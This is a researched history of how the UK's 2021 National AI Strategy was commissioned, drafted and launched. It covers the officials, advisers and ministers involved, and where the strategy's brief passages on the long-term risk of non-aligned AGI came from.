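# The officials and ministers behind the UK's 2021 National AI Strategy

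## How did the UK come to write a national AI strategy?

The UK government's *National AI Strategy* (2021) is a ten-year plan for artificial intelligence. Boris Johnson's government presented it to Parliament on 22 September 2021 as Command Paper 525. Most of it is economic policy on training more people to build AI, giving researchers and companies access to data and computing power, spreading the technology beyond London, and regulating it without slowing it down. But near the end, the government promised to take seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence". It was unusual for a British economic plan to mention that risk, which was still mainly a subject for researchers and philosophers in September 2021, fourteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

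Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI able to do most intellectual tasks that people can do, rather than just one, such as filtering spam. Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what people intend. A non-aligned system has goals or behaviour that differ from those intentions, and the worry is that people might be unable to correct such a system if it were very capable.

Ministers, officials and special advisers were behind the strategy. Officials are permanent civil servants and must be politically impartial. Special advisers are temporary appointees who advise a minister personally and are exempt from the impartiality rule.

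### The Hall–Pesenti review and the AI Sector Deal

The work that led to the strategy began in 2017, under Johnson's predecessor, Theresa May. Greg Clark, the business secretary, and Karen Bradley, the culture secretary, jointly commissioned an independent review of the AI industry, as Trendall reported in *Government urged to create dedicated AI programme for public sector* (2017). Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton, led the review with Jérôme Pesenti, chief executive of the AI firm BenevolentTech. The brief focused on industry from the start. Ministers had already identified AI as a sector in which Britain might lead the world, and on 15 October the UK government (2017) presented the review as a set of proposals for staying ahead of the competition.

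Hall and Pesenti made 18 recommendations. To get more people with advanced training, they proposed industry-funded master's degrees, extra doctoral places and a fellowship scheme for leading researchers. They also proposed "data trusts", legal frameworks for sharing data between organisations on agreed terms. They recommended that the Alan Turing Institute, a data science centre founded by five universities and a research council, become the national institute for AI. Other recommendations included a programme to help public bodies use AI and an AI Council to bring industry and academia together.

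The government responded with a funding package on 26 April 2018, when Clark and Matt Hancock, by then the digital secretary, announced a "sector deal", the May government's term for a set of commitments agreed with an industry. The UK government's *AI Sector Deal* was worth up to £0.95 billion, usually rounded to a billion. Up to £342 million came from existing budgets. The other £603 million was newly allocated, but it included contributions from companies and universities. The UK government (2018) put new private investment at almost £300 million and new public funding for AI research at more than £300 million, roughly a third of the total.

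Much of the deal's money went on research and training. The largest sum for applied work was £93 million for robots and AI in places dangerous to people, such as nuclear sites and deep mines. Up to £20 million was for AI in services such as law and insurance, and another £20 million was for technology firms with ideas for improving public services. Doctoral training centres got £100 million, towards a target of at least 1,000 government-supported PhD places at any one time by 2025. Ministers also set up a separate Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation to advise on using data and AI responsibly, but the deal contained nothing on AGI.

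### An office under two departments

The deal also provided for a new civil service unit, the Office for AI, run jointly by the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) and the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy (BEIS). The two departments advertised for a deputy director on a two-year contract at £65,000 to £80,000, according to UKAuthority's *Departments search for deputy director to coordinate work and design Grand Challenge*. Sana Khareghani later headed the unit.

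BEIS and DCMS probably shared a joint unit because both already had responsibility for AI, and this way neither had to give it up. BEIS ran the Industrial Strategy, in which "AI and data" was one of four national Grand Challenges, while DCMS ran digital and data policy. Both secretaries of state had commissioned the review, and both signed the deal that followed.

Margot James, then a minister at DCMS, described the Office in her speech at the Government Innovation Conference as "a central hub of policy expertise in AI across government". In practice, its job was to improve start-ups' access to data, expand training, and widen the use of AI in business and the public sector. The Sector Deal gave it a broader formal remit, which included working with the AI Council "to create and deliver the AI strategy", more than three years before the Office published one.

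Sharing responsibility for AI between departments made it less clear who was in charge. When the House of Lords Liaison Committee followed up the Lords' earlier AI inquiry in October 2020, it took evidence from one minister from each department (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2020). That December the committee published *AI in the UK: No Room for Complacency*. According to the law firm Wiggin's *Government publishes response to House of Lords Liaison Committee Report*, one of the main conclusions was that government needed to coordinate AI policy better. The peers meant national and local government as a whole, which one small office could hardly have fixed, but their criticism came just as the AI Council was finishing its own case for a single plan.

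### What the AI Council could do

The Sector Deal described a council with some power. It would have ministerial representation, "drive action" and oversee how the deal was carried out, and the Office for AI would report to it regularly. Ministers planned its first meeting for the second quarter of 2018, but they did not announce its members until May 2019, and the committee they set up was advisory.

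The AI Council's terms of reference made it a "non-statutory expert committee", so no Act of Parliament gave it powers or guaranteed its existence. Members served "in a personal and voluntary capacity" for up to three years and were expected to give about two days a quarter, including one half-day meeting. The Council could advise any part of government, form working groups and look out for new technology. It could not spend money, make rules or demand information from companies. Civil servants from the Office for AI, which the Council existed to advise, served as its secretariat.

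The Council did have access to government. Ministers from both departments were to attend at least once a year, and the chair was to meet the secretaries of state annually. The relevant department could reject a Council recommendation, but had to respond to it by the next meeting. This gave a group of volunteers a fair amount of leverage, provided that they agreed on what to ask for.

Twenty-one people joined the chair in the first line-up, which ministers announced in the UK government's *Leading experts appointed to AI Council*. Sorted by main affiliation at the time, they were:

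| Affiliation | Number | Members |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 7 | Alice Bentinck (Entrepreneur First), Ann Cairns (Mastercard), Chris Bishop (Microsoft), Marc Warner (Faculty), Mustafa Suleyman (DeepMind), Paul Clarke (Ocado), Priya Lakhani (CENTURY Tech) |
| Universities | 6 | Wendy Hall (Southampton), David Lane (Edinburgh Centre for Robotics), Máire O'Neill (Queen's Belfast), Neil Lawrence (Sheffield), Nick Jennings (Imperial), Pete Burnap (Cardiff) |
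| Public bodies | 4 | Alice Webb (BBC), Mark Walport (UK Research and Innovation), Patricia Hodgson (Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation), Rachel Dunscombe (NHS Digital Academy) |
| Institutes, charities and others | 4 | Adrian Smith (Alan Turing Institute), Claire Craig (Royal Society), Kriti Sharma (AI for Good), Martin Tisné (Luminate) |

The count slightly understates the weight of business, since Lawrence was also a director of machine learning at Amazon and the chair ran a company herself. Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google had bought, was the member closest to AGI research. He had left the Council by January 2021. Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, joined later. The UK government's *AI Council* page lists her in the final membership and gives June 2023 as the date of the last meeting.

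### Tabitha Goldstaub

The chair, Tabitha Goldstaub, came from business. She had co-founded Rightster, an online video distribution company, and then CognitionX, a platform that connected companies with information about AI and with experts in it. Through CognitionX she ran CogX, a London festival that had become one of the world's largest gatherings of AI specialists. She had also led the team that wrote a report on London as the "AI growth capital of Europe". Hancock announced her appointment and her second title, AI Business Champion, in June 2018 in the UK government's *World-leading expert Demis Hassabis to advise new Government Office for Artificial Intelligence*. Hall became Skills Champion on the same day.

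Goldstaub said at the time that Britain should pursue "the rapid and responsible adoption" of AI by concentrating on skills, data ethics and diversity, which would in turn bring innovation and funding. When ministers announced the members in 2019, she added that companies, academics and the public sector had to talk to one another openly if society as a whole was to gain. These are short statements for government press releases, where people rarely air doubts, so they are limited evidence of what she believed. They do show that she saw the job as getting more organisations to use AI, and use it well, with responsibility as a condition. She did not mention the long-term dangers of AI in any of them.

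The headline of the 2018 announcement named Demis Hassabis, co-founder and chief executive of DeepMind, who became an adviser to the Office for AI on the day of Goldstaub's appointment. His company was developing general-purpose learning algorithms, and he spoke of Britain making the case worldwide for AI's "safe and ethical deployment". The Office could therefore consult one of the few people then trying to build AGI, whatever use it made of his advice.

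### The AI Roadmap

The Council's main piece of work was the AI Council's *AI Roadmap*, which it published in January 2021. Its members drew on more than 100 outside experts, some of them from among the 450 or so people who had answered an open call in October 2019. They were careful about its status, calling it neither a draft strategy nor an instruction manual. It was a list of 16 recommendations under four pillars:

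- research, development and innovation
- skills and diversity
- data, infrastructure and public trust
- national, cross-sector adoption

The Council's central request was a national AI strategy that "scales up its investment for a decade and beyond". Its argument was partly about money. Germany had committed €3.1 billion to its national strategy up to 2025 and France €1.5 billion up to 2022, while the United States had announced $1 billion for a dozen new research institutes. Scotland had also begun its own strategy. The Council argued that Britain could not match the largest countries in every field, so it had to choose between fields, and someone had to decide which of the 16 recommendations came first. The Council also wanted to "double down" on existing programmes.

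Members asked for long-term public funding for the Turing Institute and for a network of regional centres, because the institute's membership model was shutting out good teams elsewhere in the country. They proposed a ten-year programme of fellowships, doctorates, master's degrees and apprenticeships, and estimated that demand would justify five to ten times as many places as Hall and Pesenti had suggested. They also wanted every child to leave school with a basic sense of how AI works. Finally, they proposed a Public Interest Data Bill that would have provided for transparency about automated decisions, a public right to give meaningful input, and enforceable sanctions.

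The strategy most clearly echoed the Council's view that Britain could become a global leader in "good governance, standards and frameworks for AI". Eight months after the Council made that recommendation, the government promised to pilot an AI Standards Hub to coordinate British work on technical standards. The strategy typically followed the Roadmap in this way. The University of Birmingham traced the finished strategy back through the Roadmap to the 2017 review and called it "reassuringly familiar".

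The Roadmap doesn't mention AGI, the alignment problem, or catastrophic or existential risk from AI. When the Council wrote about safety, it usually meant the safety of products that people would need to trust before buying them. It suggested a "moonshot", an ambitious, high-risk research programme, to develop methods for "safe, ethical, explainable and reproducible AI", with the stated aim of speeding up AI's use across many sectors. It recommended planning for "the next 10-50 years" but didn't describe what AI might be able to do by then. It also hoped for a technology that "behaves as people and businesses hope and expect". That phrase could also describe an aligned system, but the passage was about responsible practice in publicly funded research projects.

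The Council probably left long-term risk out of the Roadmap because it saw its task as getting AI built and used in Britain, and the subject did not fit among requests for PhD places and data-sharing agreements. Ignorance is a less likely explanation, because the acknowledgements include Hassabis, Ibrahim and Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist who was by then among the best-known academics warning about AI that pursues the wrong objectives. The sentence about non-aligned AGI did not come from the text of the Roadmap, so somebody introduced it by another route.

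### The commitment of March 2021

The Roadmap reached ministers at a good moment, because they owed the Lords an answer to the December report. The UK government's *Government Response to the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2021), dated 22 February, noted that the Council and the peers were sending much the same message.

In March, Oliver Dowden, the digital secretary, announced an AI strategy as part of his "Ten Tech Priorities" and promised to publish it within the year. Kwasi Kwarteng, the business secretary, joined him in the UK government's *New strategy to unleash the transformational power of Artificial Intelligence*. The strategy was to have three aims: economic growth through widespread use of AI; the "ethical, safe and trustworthy development of responsible AI"; and resilience to change through skills, talent and research. The announcement did not mention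 AGI. Ministers agreed to consider the Council's recommendations alongside views from industry, academia and civil society.

Goldstaub said the Council was "thrilled" that the government had taken up its key recommendation. Hall also welcomed the decision and pressed for the ten-year skills programme. The Council and the Office for AI had already begun asking the wider AI community for views on the Roadmap to help shape the strategy, which the Office now had six months to produce.

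## Who drafted the strategy, and which ministers launched it?

Officials in the Office for AI worked on the strategy for at least six months and reported on it to the AI Council at three meetings in 2021. The minutes of those meetings are the main public evidence of how officials drafted the strategy. Civil servants wrote them in the usual Whitehall style, recording the subject of each discussion but seldom who spoke or what they argued, so the minutes are better evidence of the timetable than of each person's position.

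### The drafting, December 2020 to September 2021

When the AI Council met on 3 December 2020, ministers had not yet promised an AI strategy. Alok Sharma, then business secretary, came mainly to discuss refreshing the Industrial Strategy (AI Council, 2020). But Goldstaub reported that the Roadmap, which came out some weeks later, was "already influencing Government policy making". Officials also explained how talking to the wider AI community could inform their strategic thinking in the new year.

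The Council next met on the morning of 11 March 2021. Dowden announced the strategy that day, according to techUK (2021), the technology industry's trade association. The AI Council's *Minutes* (2021) record that the Office's deputy head for strategy outlined the document's scope and purpose and shared its "emerging vision and priorities". Since officials already had a vision to share that morning, they must have started work before the announcement, perhaps soon after the Roadmap came out in January.

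Two other items on the March agenda were relevant to the strategy. The Office's economic adviser talked about how to measure Britain's strength in AI, and members suggested other measures. A DCMS official then described the department's work on technical standards, and members discussed what government should do to promote them. Six months later the government promised the AI Standards Hub.

By 18 May, Council members had led a series of round tables on the opportunities and challenges for AI policy. The deputy head for strategy returned with what the AI Council's *Minutes* (2021) call "emerging themes", and the Office planned further events with techUK, the CBI (an employers' group) and Tech Nation (which supported start-ups). Officials said they were consulting more widely to gather robust evidence and "to build awareness and support across the wider AI community". The Office also asked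 for the Council's continued help on diversity and public trust, which were meant to be themes throughout the document.

Two of the summer events are publicly documented. On 7 July Khareghani was due to speak about priorities for "shaping and delivering" the strategy at a conference, Westminster eForum's *The future for Artificial Intelligence in the UK* (2021), for twenty minutes including questions. On 15 July the Office and techUK planned a two-hour workshop. By then they expected the strategy to be published in the autumn. The Office wanted to hear what was stopping organisations from adopting AI in manufacturing, life sciences, telecommunications and other industries. These practical questions about the spread of the technology are much like those in the Roadmap.

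The Council also ran an online survey, which the Alan Turing Institute helped to host and analyse. The survey drew more than 400 responses. The Council published a summary in the week of 6 September, about a fortnight before the strategy appeared. That was too late for the summary to change much, but officials may have seen the answers earlier, since the Council had planned in May to run the survey within weeks. The survey was of the AI community, so ministers could learn from it what people in the field wanted but little about the views of everyone else.

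On 9 September the deputy head for strategy presented a nearly finished document. The AI Council (2021) recorded the strategy's three pillars in the same words that the government published thirteen days later, and officials had already sorted the actions under each pillar into short, medium and long term. Council members discussed the timing of publication, the overall narrative, how to spread the benefits across regions and industries, their own role in carrying out the strategy, and the Spending Review. The Treasury would not set departments' budgets until that review in October, so a strategy published in September could not promise money from them.

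The secretariat did not record any discussion of AGI, alignment or long-term risk at these three meetings. The subject could have come up in passing, since the minutes condense up to three hours of conversation into a few pages, but the secretariat would probably have mentioned a serious debate. The idea of including the subject in the strategy therefore more likely came from inside government, or from people advising the government separately, than from the Council as a body.

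The minutes give the job title, but not the name, of the official who presented the strategy each time. Six members of the Office's staff attended in September, including Khareghani, and the minutes do not link any of the other five to that title. Whoever held the post clearly had a central role in drafting the strategy.

### Sana Khareghani

Khareghani has a degree in computer science and an MBA from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, according to *Sana Khareghani*, a CogX profile from her time in office. Before joining government, she worked as a software engineer for large companies and start-ups, then as a management consultant advising senior officials in North America, Europe and the Middle East. She joined the Cabinet Office in 2013, according to *Book IWD Speaker*, an International Women's Day speakers' listing.

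So she was already a civil servant when the government chose her to lead the Office for AI in May 2018. Her first task was to carry out the AI Sector Deal, which ministers had just agreed. She had to draw up an implementation plan for each part of the deal and decide how to measure progress, according to Research Professional News' *Computer scientist to lead government's AI office* (2018). The strategy came three years into the job. Tim Cook was acting head of the Office at the Council's December 2020 meeting, but Khareghani attended all three of its 2021 meetings on the strategy.

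She was a deputy director, the most junior grade of the senior civil service. At that level she could run the drafting and settle much of the detail, but she answered to directors in two departments and, above them, to two secretaries of state. Her superiors would at least have had to accept a commitment on a subject as unusual as AGI.

Her remarks to the Council about the strategy were mostly about evidence. In March she stressed the need to keep gathering "high-quality evidence from the wider ecosystem", drawing on members' expertise and contacts. In September she thanked members for collecting views from across the AI community. She spoke as an official managing a consultation, and her remarks reveal little about what she personally wanted in the text.

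She has since become a professor of practice at King's College London and the policy lead for Responsible AI UK, a £35 million research programme. Her Responsible AI UK biography, *Professor Sana Khareghani*, credits her with "leading the team to publish" the strategy, which is consistent with the minutes.

### Who wrote it?

Logan Graham has made a much larger claim. He was a special adviser to Boris Johnson, and in the CV he supplied for a US House of Representatives hearing in December 2025, Graham wrote that he "conceived of and wrote the UK National AI Strategy". At the launch, Philp (2021), in *Minister Chris Philp's speech at the AI Summit*, gave the main credit to the Office for AI and did not name any individual. The competing credits are:

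| Who | Credit | Source of the credit |
|---|---|---|
| Office for AI | Publisher, with DCMS and BEIS | UK government, on the strategy itself |
| Office for AI | "led on developing the Strategy" | Philp, at the launch |
| AI Council | "a central role in gathering evidence" | UK government, in the strategy |
| Sana Khareghani | "leading the team to publish" it | Responsible AI UK, in her biography |
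| Logan Graham | "conceived of and wrote" it | Graham, in his CV |

In a February 2022 talk, Wendy Hall gave another account of the strategy's origins, tracing it from her 2017 review with Pesenti, through the Council's Roadmap, to the Office for AI. The Foundation for Science and Technology's *Discussion Event Record Note* (2022) summarises the talk.

Graham had an unusual background for Downing Street. Before advising a prime minister on AI, he had studied economics in British Columbia, won a Rhodes Scholarship to Oxford and written a doctorate on machine learning, including interpretability, the study of how a model arrives at its output. He had also worked at X, Google's laboratory for speculative projects, and at the medical technology company Babylon Health. In 2020 he and many others co-wrote a paper on how AI developers could earn trust by making claims about their systems that others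 could verify.

His CV says he worked in Downing Street from July 2020 to July 2022 and was Johnson's lead adviser on AI. Three Cabinet Office publications support the dates. The *Annual Report on Special Advisers 2020* (2020) lists him among the Prime Minister's advisers on 15 December 2020. The *Annual Report on Special Advisers 2021* (2021) lists him as one of 43 people under Johnson's name on 30 June 2021, midway through the drafting, and the *Special adviser data releases* (2022) list him again a year later. All three put him in the second-highest of four pay bands, on £80,000 to £84,999. They do not give advisers' subjects, so they do not confirm that he led on AI.

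The Council's minutes connect him with AI more directly. He attended the December 2020 meeting and all three in 2021 as a member of 10DS, the Prime Minister's data science team. In December he had his own agenda item and spoke about AI's role in the industries of the future. Members then discussed the "ambition and vision" for the British AI industry, how to spread the technology, and "the importance of long-term thinking and measuring outcomes". "Long-term thinking" probably meant planning over many years, since the conversation was about industry. The strategy later gave prominence to a ten-year horizon and the "diffusion" of AI across the economy. The Roadmap had similar themes, however, so the minutes are evidence that he was involved early, but not that the ideas were his.

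The secretariat listed Graham as an official in December and March, and as an observer in May and September. It may have moved him simply because he was a senior outsider to the Office, like the other observers, who were the departments' chief scientific advisers and the head of the main public research funder. The change does not necessarily mean that he had less to do with the strategy.

Graham is unlikely to have "conceived of" the strategy in the sense of being the first to think of having one. The Sector Deal had given the Office for AI the job of creating a national AI strategy in 2018, two years before he arrived, and the Council publicly asked for one in January 2021. His claim is more plausible if he meant that he persuaded Downing Street to take up the idea, or that he worked out the document's argument. An adviser close to the Prime Minister could have done either without appearing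 in any minutes.

An adviser could certainly have drafted large parts of the text. The Cabinet Office describes special advisers as working "closely alongside civil servants", and James Phillips, another of Johnson's science advisers, recalled in Statecraft's *How to Build the British ARPA* that they had great freedom to find opportunities and push them forward. But the strategy runs to more than sixty pages and contains dozens of actions for different parts of government. The Ministry of Defence was to publish its own AI strategy, the Department for Education was to support training courses, and the Intellectual Property Office was to consult on copyright. Somebody had to agree each action with the body concerned. That is ordinary work for a policy unit, but a lot for one adviser who also covered research funding, data policy and technology security.

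Graham also wrote in his CV that he "established" a new science agency modelled on the American defence research agency DARPA. Phillips, who worked on it too, described a group that included several advisers, the government's chief scientific adviser, the head of the research funder and civil servants. People often shorten descriptions of joint work this way in a CV, and Graham may have used "wrote" in the same way. But his claim is unlikely to be baseless, because he made it in a document for Congress, where former colleagues could see it and object.

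None of the other accounts of the strategy's origins mentions Graham, but that is weak evidence against his involvement. Phillips did not discuss the strategy at all, and Philp credited the Office in a launch speech, where ministers rarely thank special advisers by name. Most likely, Graham helped to set the direction from Downing Street and wrote or rewrote some of the text, while Khareghani's team ran the consultation, negotiated with departments and produced most of the document. Earlier drafts or the recollections of the Office's staff could show whether this gives Graham too little credit, but the minutes and staff lists cannot.

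Graham left government in July 2022 and joined Anthropic, the American AI company, that November. He runs its Frontier Red Team, which tests whether new models have dangerous abilities, such as helping people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. According to his CV, he built the first system for testing whether the most advanced models threaten national security. He still led the team in April 2026, when he appeared in Fox Business' *Anthropic's Logan Graham addresses Mythos investigation and the future of cybersecurity* (2026). In Fox Business' *Anthropic calls for industry-wide AI safety standards*, he argued for testing models early to find out what could go wrong. His later career shows that he takes the dangers of advanced AI seriously, which makes it more plausible that he wanted them in the strategy, but it is weak evidence about what he did in 2021.

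### The ministers

Johnson reshuffled his cabinet in September 2021, between the Council's last discussion of the strategy and its publication. Nadine Dorries replaced Dowden at DCMS, and Chris Philp became the technology minister under her. Both had been in post for about a week on launch day. Kwasi Kwarteng stayed at BEIS, so he was the only launch minister who had been responsible for the strategy while officials drafted it.

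Dowden did more to bring about the strategy than Dorries or Philp. He announced it in March and told the Council the same day that its members would have a leading role in informing it. He argued for it on economic grounds, telling the Council that technology companies were helping Britain to recover from the pandemic, and in the UK government announcement he promised "the most pro-tech government ever". By September the three pillars had replaced his March aims, and the nearest equivalent to "safe and trustworthy" AI was a system of regulation that would encourage innovation and protect the public.

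In the March announcement, Kwarteng focused on faster diagnosis of disease, better control of home heating, skilled jobs and productivity. He wanted the strategy to help companies bring new technologies to market. In September he and Dorries signed a foreword titled "Our ten-year plan to make Britain a global AI superpower". They promised growth in every part of the country, the world's "most pro-innovation regulatory environment", and AI that would help with problems such as climate change. They did not mention AGI or safety, and the closest they came to discussing a danger was to say that AI helps to prevent fraud.

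Dorries presented the strategy to the Commons in a written statement, DCMS's *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2021). She called it "a step change in the Government's approach to this transformative technology", set out the three pillars, and said that the Office for AI would publish a plan for tracking its success. The statement also contained nothing on AGI or safety. Lord Parkinson of Whitley Bay, a DCMS minister, repeated her words to the Lords on 11 October in DCMS's *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2021).

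The statement is a poor guide to what Dorries thought. It describes the three pillars in the same words that officials had shown the Council before she took office, and several other sentences come almost unchanged from the foreword. Civil servants usually prepare such statements, and after a week in the job she had little reason to rewrite one.

Philp handled most of the public launch. On 22 September he spoke at the AI Summit, an industry event during London Tech Week, and said it was his first speech in the post. He mentioned his physics degree and a distribution business he had co-founded at 21, which had used software to predict what stock to order. He compared AI to electricity, as the computer scientist Andrew Ng had, and said Britain could catch up with the United States and China. He thanked the AI Council and said the Office for AI had consulted "literally hundreds of organisations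 and individuals" since the Roadmap.

He did not mention AGI. He used the word "safety" once, in a promise to update guidance on "AI ethics and safety in the public sector", which covers how public bodies use AI. He also promised to "keep regulatory intervention to a minimum" and to approach regulation with a "permissive mindset", while avoiding harm to the public "where there is evidence it exists". That test suits a product that is already hurting people much better than a system nobody has built yet, because evidence of harm from such a system might arrive too late.

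The UK Government's press release, *New ten-year plan to make the UK a global AI superpower*, contained just as little about AGI and its long-term risks. Philp was the only serving minister among the fifteen people quoted. Hassabis, whose company was trying to build AGI, spoke of faster scientific discovery and "the scale of the opportunity". The other contributors included Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, and executives from Rolls-Royce, GSK and BT, and none of them mentioned AGI or its long-term risks.

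The launch was aimed at companies and investors, which is probably enough to explain the omission. New ministers reading from officials' drafts had no reason to pick out a short passage near the end of a long economic plan. Their silence doesn't show that they objected to the passage, or even that they had noticed it. But nobody who launched the strategy argued for the passage at the launch, and the ministers named on the strategy had not publicly connected themselves with the subject.

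## What did the strategy say about AGI, and how was it received?

The strategy had three pillars. The government would invest in the people, data, computing power and finance that AI developers need. It would also help businesses and public services in every region to use AI. Finally, it would regulate AI to protect the public without discouraging new products.

Long-term risk is a very small part of the strategy. The two passages that discuss AGI total just over 600 words in a document of more than sixty pages, and much of that text concerns dangers that already existed. Two of the 39 actions in the summary table deal with long-term or catastrophic risk.

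### "The longer term"

The first passage, in the introduction, begins sceptically. The government wrote that excitement about AI had repeatedly given way to "AI winters", periods of disappointment, because the promised advances always stayed "about 20 years away". It then acknowledged that AGI "may seem like a science fiction concept" but said that concern about unaligned systems was "by no means restricted to the fringes of the field".

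The footnotes in the UK government's web version of the strategy cite three sources for this: a 2016 article in *Technology Review* by the political scientist Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell, "Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence"; Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019); and a 2021 paper on the ethics of AI from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. Citing GCHQ probably also helped by showing officials elsewhere in Whitehall that a security agency was thinking about the ethics of AI.

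The National AI Strategy set out the commitment in two sentences. In the first, the government put its "first focus" on the economic and social effects of systems "that exist today". In the second, it took "the firm stance" that Britain must watch how the technology develops, take the possibility of AGI seriously, and "actively direct the technology in a peaceful, human-aligned direction". A small office can watch the technology, but directing it is far harder because private companies develop it, many of them abroad. The strategy did not explain how Britain would do this.

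The National AI Strategy then hedged again. It said that AGI would transform almost every aspect of life, but that other challenges could arrive much sooner, and that AI could change the world as the car and the internet had "long before any system 'wakes up'". That phrase is misleading. People who worry about alignment do not assume that a machine must become conscious to be dangerous, because a system without consciousness could still pursue the wrong goal very effectively. A specialist in alignment would probably have cut the phrase, so someone who knew the subject less well seems to have worked on the passage.

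### "AI risk, safety, and long-term development"

The second passage closes the third pillar, just before the list of actions. In its first sentence, which made the strategy unusual, the government says it takes seriously the long-term risk of non-aligned AGI and "the unforeseeable changes that it would mean for the UK and the world". This passage doesn't mention science fiction or failed predictions. But the sentence describes only an attitude, and the government gave no view of how likely the risk was or when it might arise.

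The next sentence covers risks in the "here and now": deepfakes, misinformation from authoritarian regimes, and attacks on consumers or infrastructure. The strategy then separates the danger of "bad actors using AI" from "risks inherent in unsafe future versions of the technology itself". This distinction is useful for a government because security agencies spend most of their time looking for people who intend harm, whereas a non-aligned system could do harm even if everyone who built it meant well.

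Several of the commitments that follow were plans that the government already had. A forthcoming resilience strategy would review emerging technologies, the Ministry of Defence would explain how it developed and used AI, and ministers would use their powers over foreign investment against "a small number of potentially concerning actors". The drafters also said that work on AI theory in a new national research programme would "support safety", and that central government would treat AI, "narrow and more general", as a top-level security issue. They made three more specific promises about safety:

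- **Horizon scanning.** The government would set up "medium and long term horizon scanning functions", meaning teams or routines for spotting important developments early, to make itself more aware of AI safety.
- **Assessment across government.** The Office for AI would coordinate work "to accurately assess long term AI safety and risks". This would include evaluating the government's technical expertise and the value of research infrastructure.
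- **Catastrophic risks.** The government would work with national security bodies, defence and leading researchers on risks of catastrophe from AI.

The strategy presents these promises inconsistently. Horizon scanning appears only in the summary table at the front, and the assessment led by the Office for AI appears only in the third pillar, though the two may be descriptions of the same work. Version 1.2 of the printed document lists horizon scanning among actions for the next six months, which would mean by March 2022, while the web version allows six to twelve months.

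The strategy's summary and its list of actions word the promise on catastrophic risks differently. In the summary, officials and researchers would try to understand "what public sector actions can safely advance AI and mitigate catastrophic risks", as long-term work at least twelve months away. In the list of actions, they would try to understand "how to anticipate and prevent catastrophic risks". The second version aims higher, at preventing catastrophe rather than mitigating it, and drops the aim of advancing AI. Both versions commit the government only to understanding the problem.

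None of the three promises came with a budget, because the Spending Review was still to come. The government also did not say how anyone would judge whether it had kept them. It planned to publish numerical indicators for the strategy as a whole but suggested none for safety. Officials could reasonably have reported progress on the third promise after a few meetings with researchers.

### Dominic Cummings

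If the AGI passages did not come from the AI Council, the best-known possible source inside government is Dominic Cummings, Johnson's chief adviser from July 2019. In March 2019 he published *On the referendum #31*, a blog post that dealt partly with AGI and the alignment problem.

Cummings called himself "extremely non-expert but interested", but he had read widely, and he fairly described the disagreement among experts about when human-level AI would arrive. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, had given even odds of it by 2028, while two physicists whom Cummings trusted thought 50 to 80 years more likely. Cummings thought American leaders might spend at least 5 to 8 per cent of national income on AGI if they came to fear losing a race for it to China. He also described a dilemma about secrecy. Open systems tend to be more secure because outsiders find their flaws, but that process relies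 on trial and error. He quoted the alignment researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's warning that with a machine smarter than its makers "you have to get it right on the first try".

The post shows that a man who soon became one of the most powerful people in government took the risk seriously. He complained that the few people who worried about AI safety had "almost zero overlap with the policy/government world". In January 2020 he put a quotation from Yudkowsky at the top of a public advertisement for jobs working with him in Downing Street.

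However, the case for his direct influence on the strategy is weak. He left in November 2020, four months before ministers announced plans for one. His remedies were a new institution with global reach and an alliance of technical experts, political "renegades" and the public, and neither is in the strategy. He might still have had an indirect effect by making the subject respectable in Downing Street or by bringing in people who cared about it. Logan Graham, who says he wrote the strategy, arrived in July 2020, while Cummings was still there. But no public record shows Cummings asking Graham or anyone else to put AGI into an AI strategy.

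### "Future Proof"

There is better evidence for the influence of a think tank, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. On 2 June 2021, while officials were drafting the strategy, it published *Future Proof*, a report on risks that could kill a large part of humanity or all of it (Ord, Mercer and Dannreuther, 2021). *Future Proof* concentrated on biological threats and AI because policymakers paid them less attention than climate change or nuclear weapons. Toby Ord was a philosopher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Angus Mercer and Sophie Dannreuther ran the think tank and had both worked in government. Three specialists contributed to the AI chapter: Jess Whittlestone of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, Jade Leung of OpenAI, and Markus Anderljung of the Future of Humanity Institute.

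The report was an attempt to influence the strategy, among other documents. Ord and colleagues wanted ministers to build extreme risks into the "upcoming AI strategy", and they offered recommendations for the next twelve months, with costs where they could estimate them. They praised the government for setting up the Office for AI and the AI Council, but thought it spent very little on foreseeing the full range of risks that worried safety researchers. They warned that "a human-level AI that is not aligned with human objectives and values" would pose an extreme risk. Their main recommendations on AI compare with the strategy as follows:

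| Recommendation, June 2021 | Estimated annual cost | Nearest wording in the strategy, September 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Improve foresight and tracking of progress in AI | £600,000 | Horizon scanning; "a more precise and timely approach to monitoring progress on AI" |
| Bring more technical AI experts into government | £1.5 million | "evaluating technical expertise in government" |
| Give researchers free computing power for safety work and socially useful AI | About £35 million | A review of the UK's computing needs; assessing "the value of research infrastructure" |
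| Spend more on AI safety research | None given | Work on AI theory in the national research programme to "support safety" |
| Test AI systems for flaws throughout their lives | £200,000 | None among the listed actions |
| Keep AI out of the command of nuclear weapons | None given | None among the listed actions |
| Change the Ministry of Defence's definition of lethal autonomous weapons | None given | None among the listed actions |

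The first two rows are the closest match. The think tank asked for foresight, progress tracking and technical expertise, and the government included weaker versions of all three in the strategy's short passage on safety. The report proposed a fellowship scheme, specialist posts in named departments, a fund for salaries and training for existing civil servants, but the government promised only to evaluate the expertise it had. The strategy also contains no counterpart to the most specific defence proposals, perhaps because the Ministry of Defence was about to publish its own AI strategy.

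The strategy's resemblance to *Future Proof* doesn't prove that the report influenced it, since tracking a fast-moving technology and hiring people who understand it are fairly obvious ideas. None of the 54 footnotes in the web version of the strategy cites *Future Proof* or Ord's book *The Precipice*, and in its acknowledgements the government thanks the AI Council and people who shared their views. The terms also differ, with the think tank writing about "human-level" AI and the government about AGI. Some supporters of the think tank later pointed to the AGI passage as evidence that the report had influenced policy at the highest levels. The public evidence for that claim is the similar wording and the order in which the two documents appeared.

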